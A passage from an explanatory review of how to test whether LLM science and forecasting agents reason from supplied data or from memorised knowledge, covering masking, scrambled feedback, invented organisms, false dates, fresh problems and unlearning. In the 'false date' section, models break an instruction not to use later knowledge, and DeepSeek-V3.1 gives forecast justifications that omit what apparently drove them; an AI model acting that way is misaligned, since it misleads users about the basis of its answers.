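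Knowledge had a smaller effect in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, which tested newer models against statistical methods that other researchers had developed for the same datasets. Compared with prompts stripped of chemistry, the full prompts helped about as much as one extra round of experiments out of ten. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 rounds, so the benefit could be zero. No set-up decisively beat the best statistical methods on average, though the language models won on two datasets.

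Names sometimes hurt performance. When the protein was TrpB, GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids (those with ring-shaped side chains), even though they gave worse results on average. TrpB helps make tryptophan, which is itself aromatic, so the model may have been following that association.

### Matching the test to the claim

Masking is the right way to test whether an agent can infer an answer from supplied data, as it must for a newly invented solvent. A high score on acetone and chloroform by name would be poor evidence of this ability. If the score falls when letters replace the names, the agent depended on something in the names, and the further observations can show what it was.

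The main test of whether an agent is useful to a working chemist should keep the names. Hiding them would penalise the agent for lacking information that every user would give it, and would prevent it from warning that an entrainer such as benzene is toxic. The evaluator still has to guard against instance recall, ideally by using unpublished problems that involve familiar substances. A masked run is still useful for auditing choices that may depend on the names, such as GPT-5.4's preference for aromatic amino acids.

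Some buyers need both results. An agent at a company that develops solvents will handle well-known and new liquids in the same process, and a single average score could hide a failure on the new ones.

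## Controls that change the data, the dates or the task

Masking changes only the names in a problem. Other controls change the data, the stated date, the task or the model itself.

### Scrambled experimental results

Suppose an agent chooses genes to switch off in cells, sees which ones had the desired effect, and then chooses the next batch. An evaluator can keep the gene names but report each gene's result under another gene's name. The agent can still use everything it remembers about the genes, but it can't learn anything true about them from the experiment. If it finds as many useful genes as it did with the correct results, it was learning little from those results.

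In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran this test on BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing agent for planning gene experiments. In each of five rounds, the agent picked 128 of more than 18,000 genes, and the software looked up the outcomes in a table of past measurements. The researchers shuffled the measured values and the labels marking each gene as a hit or a miss. Shuffling preserves the overall spread of results, so the false feedback looks normal.

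The table adds up the hits from five datasets, averaged over five runs. Picking genes at random would find about 150.

| Model | True results | Scrambled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |

All three models did slightly better with false results. Gupta and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge determined the models' choices. That fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found far more hits than random picking would, but not Qwen-2-7B. Qwen-2-7B did no better than chance, so it apparently used neither the results nor any helpful knowledge of the genes.

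Scrambling the results is a fair test only if the true results contain something to learn. Gupta and colleagues also ran two conventional statistical methods, which clearly beat chance on only two of the five datasets. On the other three, ignoring the results would barely have affected an agent's performance. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was just as insensitive to scrambling on the two informative datasets, with 138 hits from true results and 137 from scrambled ones, so the conclusion holds for that model.

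Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, ran 800 replicated experiments on data from Cell Painting, which stains parts of a cell so that software can measure changes in its appearance. An agent that revised its hypotheses after each round found more hits than one that relied only on its training. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the hit labels, a difference of 13.0 hits (p = 0.003).

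The result depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best way of using feedback added 0.8 hits, which could easily be chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it added 11.0. Wainrib and colleagues also report that the upgrade cut the rate of hallucinated genes from 33–45% to 3–9%. An agent that wastes a third of its requests gets fewer results to learn from, so the older model may have failed partly because its output was unreliable. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of hallucinated genes.

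Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) returned to the dispute in *Biology-in-the-loop*, using 20 CRISPR screens, which switch off genes across the whole genome. Their agents chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. A score of 1 means an agent found as many hits as random picking would.

| Model | Results shown | Results left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |

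Every language model they tested this way did worse without the results, so all apparently learned something from feedback. But these two kept more than 90% of their scores without the results. A program that Edwards and colleagues had trained on 1,349 earlier screens gained considerably more from the results, which shows that the language models missed useful information.

Leaving results out is a milder control than scrambling them. Suppose an agent finds 60 hits with true results, 55 with none and 47 with scrambled ones. Leaving the results out lowers the score by five, which is how much they helped. Scrambling them lowers it by 13, because scrambled results also mislead an agent that relies on them. Leaving results out is therefore better for measuring how much feedback helps, but scrambling shows more clearly whether the agent uses it.

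Neither version shows what kind of memory produced the rest of the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.38 could come from general knowledge of genes or from recall of the published hits, since the test screens date from 2022 onwards and the model's training data may include the papers that reported them. Edwards and colleagues also chose only screens on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already ranked genes with some success, which favours prior knowledge.

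The evaluator also has to scramble every copy of the results. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system for planning experiments. Its control scrambled the results that updated the system's hypotheses, but two other components kept the true history. Over six paired runs, the best result found was 0.0275 higher with true feedback, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.085. This can't show that the system ignores feedback, because the true results still reached it through those two components.

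### Organisms and chemicals that do not exist

A model may still recognise a renamed planning task because its rules are unchanged. An invented world has new rules as well as new names, so the model has no published answer to recall and no prior knowledge of the world's contents.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *LUCA*, built such a world at the company Relation Therapeutics. Each organism in their main tests is a simulated network of 20 genes with labels such as G001. Some genes raise the activity of others and some lower it. The simulator repeatedly updates every gene with the rule

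activity = σ(β × (weighted sum of the other genes' activities + external signals + bias))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) keeps the activity between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply a gene responds. The simulator also adds a little noise. The agent has 31 experiments in which it can block or boost genes and observe three traits. It then predicts what happens when two genes change at once, and earns credit for each trait it predicts to within 0.10.

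Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.900 on organisms of medium difficulty, but even a program that ran no experiments and always predicted 0.5 scored 0.633.

Gogleva and colleagues then checked whether the invented names mattered. They gave the same organisms real human gene names, such as TP53 and BRCA1, and ran 320 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1. In some prompts they invited the model to use its biological knowledge, and in others they told it that knowledge was irrelevant. Real names never changed an average score by more than 0.058. Under the standard prompt, Opus scored 0.908 with real names and 0.917 with invented ones.

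This result is expected because the software assigned the real names to genes at random. Knowing what TP53 does in people could not help with a network in which "TP53" does something else. The test shows that irrelevant names did little harm, but it did not measure how much correct names would help.

In a second check, the researchers reversed every organism, so that genes which had raised the activity of others now lowered it, and vice versa. An agent that relied on expectations about real gene networks should do worse on the reversed version. Six of the seven language models showed no clear difference over 20 pairs, and GPT-4o did better on the reversed organisms. But the test is not very sensitive, and a moderate effect of prior expectations remains possible. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, did better on the normal organisms by 0.067, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.150. The test also gave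 prior expectations little chance to affect the results. Reversal raises the share of links that lower activity in a medium organism from about 30% to about 70%, but names like G012 and G018 gave the models no basis for expectations about specific links.

Inventing the world also doesn't guarantee that a successful agent has understood it. Some organisms had a fault that the agent had to diagnose before trying a cure. On the medium ones, Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 but scored only 0.55 for diagnosis. In one easier session, it blamed G012 and restored the organism by blocking that gene, although the real fault was in G018. Recall was impossible, yet the right outcome came from a wrong explanation. (A note from November 2026 warns that the researchers have since fixed faults in the software, so new runs may give different numbers.)

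In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find out what a simulated chemical reactor could do. The reactor imitates equipment that chipmakers use to grow very thin films. The researchers hoped the agent would find a technique in which two gases enter by turns. Each gas reacts only until it has covered the surface, so an engineer can build a film one layer at a time. The agent could see only the pressure and the weight of the film.

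The agent discovered this behaviour in all three runs with two chemicals that reacted quickly. When the researchers made one reaction slow and its chemical less volatile, the agent never found it, even with twice the reactor time. After they told it roughly how much a single layer weighs, it succeeded in one of three runs. With four chemicals, each of three runs found a different part of what was possible. These are too few runs to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can fail on unfamiliar chemicals because it explores too little.

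Werbrouck and colleagues write that the agent had no prior knowledge of the chemicals. That is doubtful for the four-chemical version, because they modelled A, B, C and D on hydrogen fluoride, water, trimethylaluminium and ethanol. Water and trimethylaluminium are the textbook pair for growing films this way. The agent never saw those names, and the simulator used simplified properties, so this test falls somewhere between masking real chemicals and inventing new ones.

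The agent has more room to rely on what it already knows about methods. The researchers removed words such as "precursor" and "saturation" from the prompt to avoid hinting at the technique, but they suspect that "monolayer" gave it away. The prompt's example recipe also shows the technique's basic pattern of letting in chemical A, waiting, and then letting in chemical B.

### The same data under a false date

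Zhu and colleagues hid the dates in their trading data. An evaluator can also replace the dates with false ones to test whether a forecasting model is using memorized information about a period.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), from the Bank of Russia, changes the date in a forecasting prompt while keeping the data the same. One prompt gives the US interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%, and asks for the interest rate a year later. One version is dated May 2005 and the other February 2030. Both forbid the model to use knowledge from after May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. A model that follows this instruction has the same information in both versions, so it should give the same range of forecasts.

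They repeated this for three economic indicators and three models with public weights (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) at 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. To compare two sets of 100 forecasts, they measured the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, then shuffled the forecasts between the sets 10,000 times to see how often chance alone gives a gap that large. With 80 dates, some gaps will look significant by luck, so they multiplied the smallest p-value for each model and indicator by 80. The result was still 0.008 or less in every case, so all three models failed the test.

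The largest differences came around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8% and inflation 3.7%. Given the true date, the models treated these figures as the start of a recession, but when the date was changed to 2030 they gave more weight to inflation and forecast higher interest rates. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its 2008 forecasts without mentioning the crisis, and its arguments would have looked sound without the 2030 forecasts for comparison.

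A model can fail the test without remembering the outcome it was forecasting, because it may have used facts already known at the forecast date. A forecaster in November 2008, for example, would have known that banks were collapsing. The prompt forbade the model to use that fact, but a model could use it without knowing what interest rates did next. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test, which moved the knowledge limit up to the forecast date. The models failed again, though this test can't separate knowledge of events before the forecast from knowledge of the outcome either. The clearest sign that a model recalled outcomes is Qwen3 Instruct's written explanation of a forecast dated August 2008, which referred to the steep fall in oil prices later that year.

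Models might also react to the year 2030 itself. To check, the researchers moved the knowledge limit to August 2025 and compared forecasts for various future dates. The date usually mattered much less in this comparison, although Qwen3 Instruct's growth forecasts varied with the month. Matching forecasts for 2005 and 2030 would prove little, since a model might recognise 2005 from the three figures and use the same memories under both dates.

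### Problems newer than the model

A model can't have memorised an answer that did not exist during its training. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on unpublished figures for 16 US economic indicators, including inflation and unemployment. In its benchmark, LiveMacroEval, agents with web search estimate each figure every hour until the government publishes it.

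The main score compares an agent with the Bloomberg survey of professional economists. It gives more weight to indicators whose surprises have moved share prices in the past:

score = (survey's error − agent's error) ÷ (survey's error + agent's error)

The scores are based on squared errors in predicting how share prices react to each release. A score of 0 means a tie with the economists, and 1 would be perfect. For figures released between December 2025 and May 2026, GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three agents scored lower.

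This control prevents an agent from recalling the answer but still lets it use general knowledge of the economy. An agent with web search could also copy someone else's forecast. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues checked for that in three ways and found no sign of it.

An agent with web search loses this protection as soon as the answer is public. When the researchers let the agents continue for five days after a release, the agents' estimates jumped to the published figure. An agent without web search keeps the protection until its developer trains a new model on text that includes the answer. Training text that runs to the end of 2026 could include every figure from that first test.

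Each new model therefore needs new questions, which may be easier or harder than the old ones. For a fair comparison, an evaluator must also run an older model on the new questions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did something similar in July and August 2026, when they tested a team of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team scored +0.020, and the same model working alone over the same period scored −0.080.

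A chemical company can make the protection against recall last longer by measuring a new mixture and keeping the results private. But if the mixture resembles a published one, an agent may still adapt a flowsheet it remembers.

### Blocking a name inside the model

The controls so far leave a model's knowledge of methods intact. Removing that requires changing the model, or at least what it can write.

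Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried both with 20 algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They set programming problems that a solution passes only if it runs about as fast as the target algorithm. In the simpler version, they left the model unchanged but prevented it from writing tokens in the algorithm's name. This alone cut the success rate by 19% to 39%.

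The model still had all its knowledge of the algorithm, so either the name helped it reach that knowledge or the block disrupted its writing in some other way. Fragments of a name, such as "Prim" or "Gray", also occur in ordinary words. An evaluator who uses this control should also block equally common but unrelated tokens for comparison.

In the stronger version, the researchers trained the knowledge out of three small models, a process called unlearning. Another model judged their answers to questions about the target algorithm and rewarded those that were readable but revealed nothing about it. After this training, their answers revealed nothing about the target in 90% to 96% of test questions, on average. For nine of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models then recovered the algorithm unless the prompt contained hints.

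Success with hints helps to explain the failures. These are the success rates of one unlearned model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Algorithm | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Moore vote (finding a majority) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Inverse Burrows–Wheeler (undoing a text transform) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hierholzer (a route using every link once) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

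The second and third rows are good evidence that the model could not invent the method, because it could program the method perfectly once it had the steps. The last row is not good evidence of this, because the model nearly always failed even when it had the steps.

Unlearning can make a model look more inventive than it is, because some knowledge of the algorithm may survive, or less inventive, because the training may damage related skills. Zhao, Luo and colleagues conclude that current language models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms. Their results don't support a conclusion that broad, because their unlearned models have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

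### Choosing controls for a process-design test

The table compares how each control affects the three kinds of remembered material. The entries for substances in the last two rows are extrapolations, because Zhao, Luo and colleagues tested only algorithms.

| Control | Instance recall | Substance knowledge | Method knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked names | removed, unless the data reveal the names | removed, unless the data reveal the names | kept |
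| Scrambled results | kept | kept | kept |
| Invented substances | removed | removed | kept |
| False dates | reduced, if the date triggers it | mostly kept | kept |
| New problems | removed until the answer is public | kept | kept |
| Blocked names | reduced | reduced | reduced, for a blocked method |
| Unlearning | mostly removed, for the chosen target | mostly removed, for the chosen target | mostly removed, for the chosen target |

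Scrambling removes only the fourth source, inference from the supplied data, so it keeps the other three. The table omits transformed target values because they protect only numerical targets, and the target here is a flowsheet.

After masking, the two main doubts about an agent like BASF's are whether it recognised the liquids from their properties and whether it used the azeotrope data at all. Invented liquids would address the first doubt and changed data would address the second, so these two controls would complement masking best. False dates would not help, because benzene boils at the same temperature in any year. Unlearning requires a model's weights, which Anthropic does not publish for Claude Opus 4.6. New mixtures would help, but they are expensive to measure, and the model would still know about the substances in them.

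Inventing liquids takes little work when a simulator calculates their behaviour from a few constants. In one simple textbook model of mixtures, the share of A in the azeotrope is

share of A = ½ × (1 − ln(pB ÷ pA) ÷ M)

where pA and pB are the vapour pressures of the pure liquids at the azeotrope's boiling point, and M measures how strongly the two liquids resist mixing. Take M = 1.5. If pB ÷ pA is 2.46, the azeotrope contains 20% A, and if it is 1.82, the azeotrope contains 30% A. The evaluator can choose vapour pressures that give any such pair of values at two column pressures, then search a property database to make sure that the result doesn't resemble a real mixture.

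The evaluator can build each problem in two thermodynamically consistent versions. In version 1, the azeotrope moves from 20% A at low pressure to 30% at high pressure. In version 2, it moves from 30% to 20%. With a feed of 57% A, as with n-propanol and benzene, version 1 needs the low-pressure column first and version 2 needs the high-pressure column first. Both need a recycle of 86 moles per 100 moles of feed, so they are about equally hard. Scrambling the data at random would not work, because it could produce liquids that break the laws of thermodynamics, and the agent might notice.

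The evaluator should count how often the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always puts the low-pressure column first would solve half the problems but none of the pairs, and one that guessed the order each time would solve about a quarter of the pairs. An agent that solves nearly all the pairs must be using the azeotrope data. If it also does as well on these liquids as on masked real ones of similar difficulty, recognising the real ones probably gave it little help.
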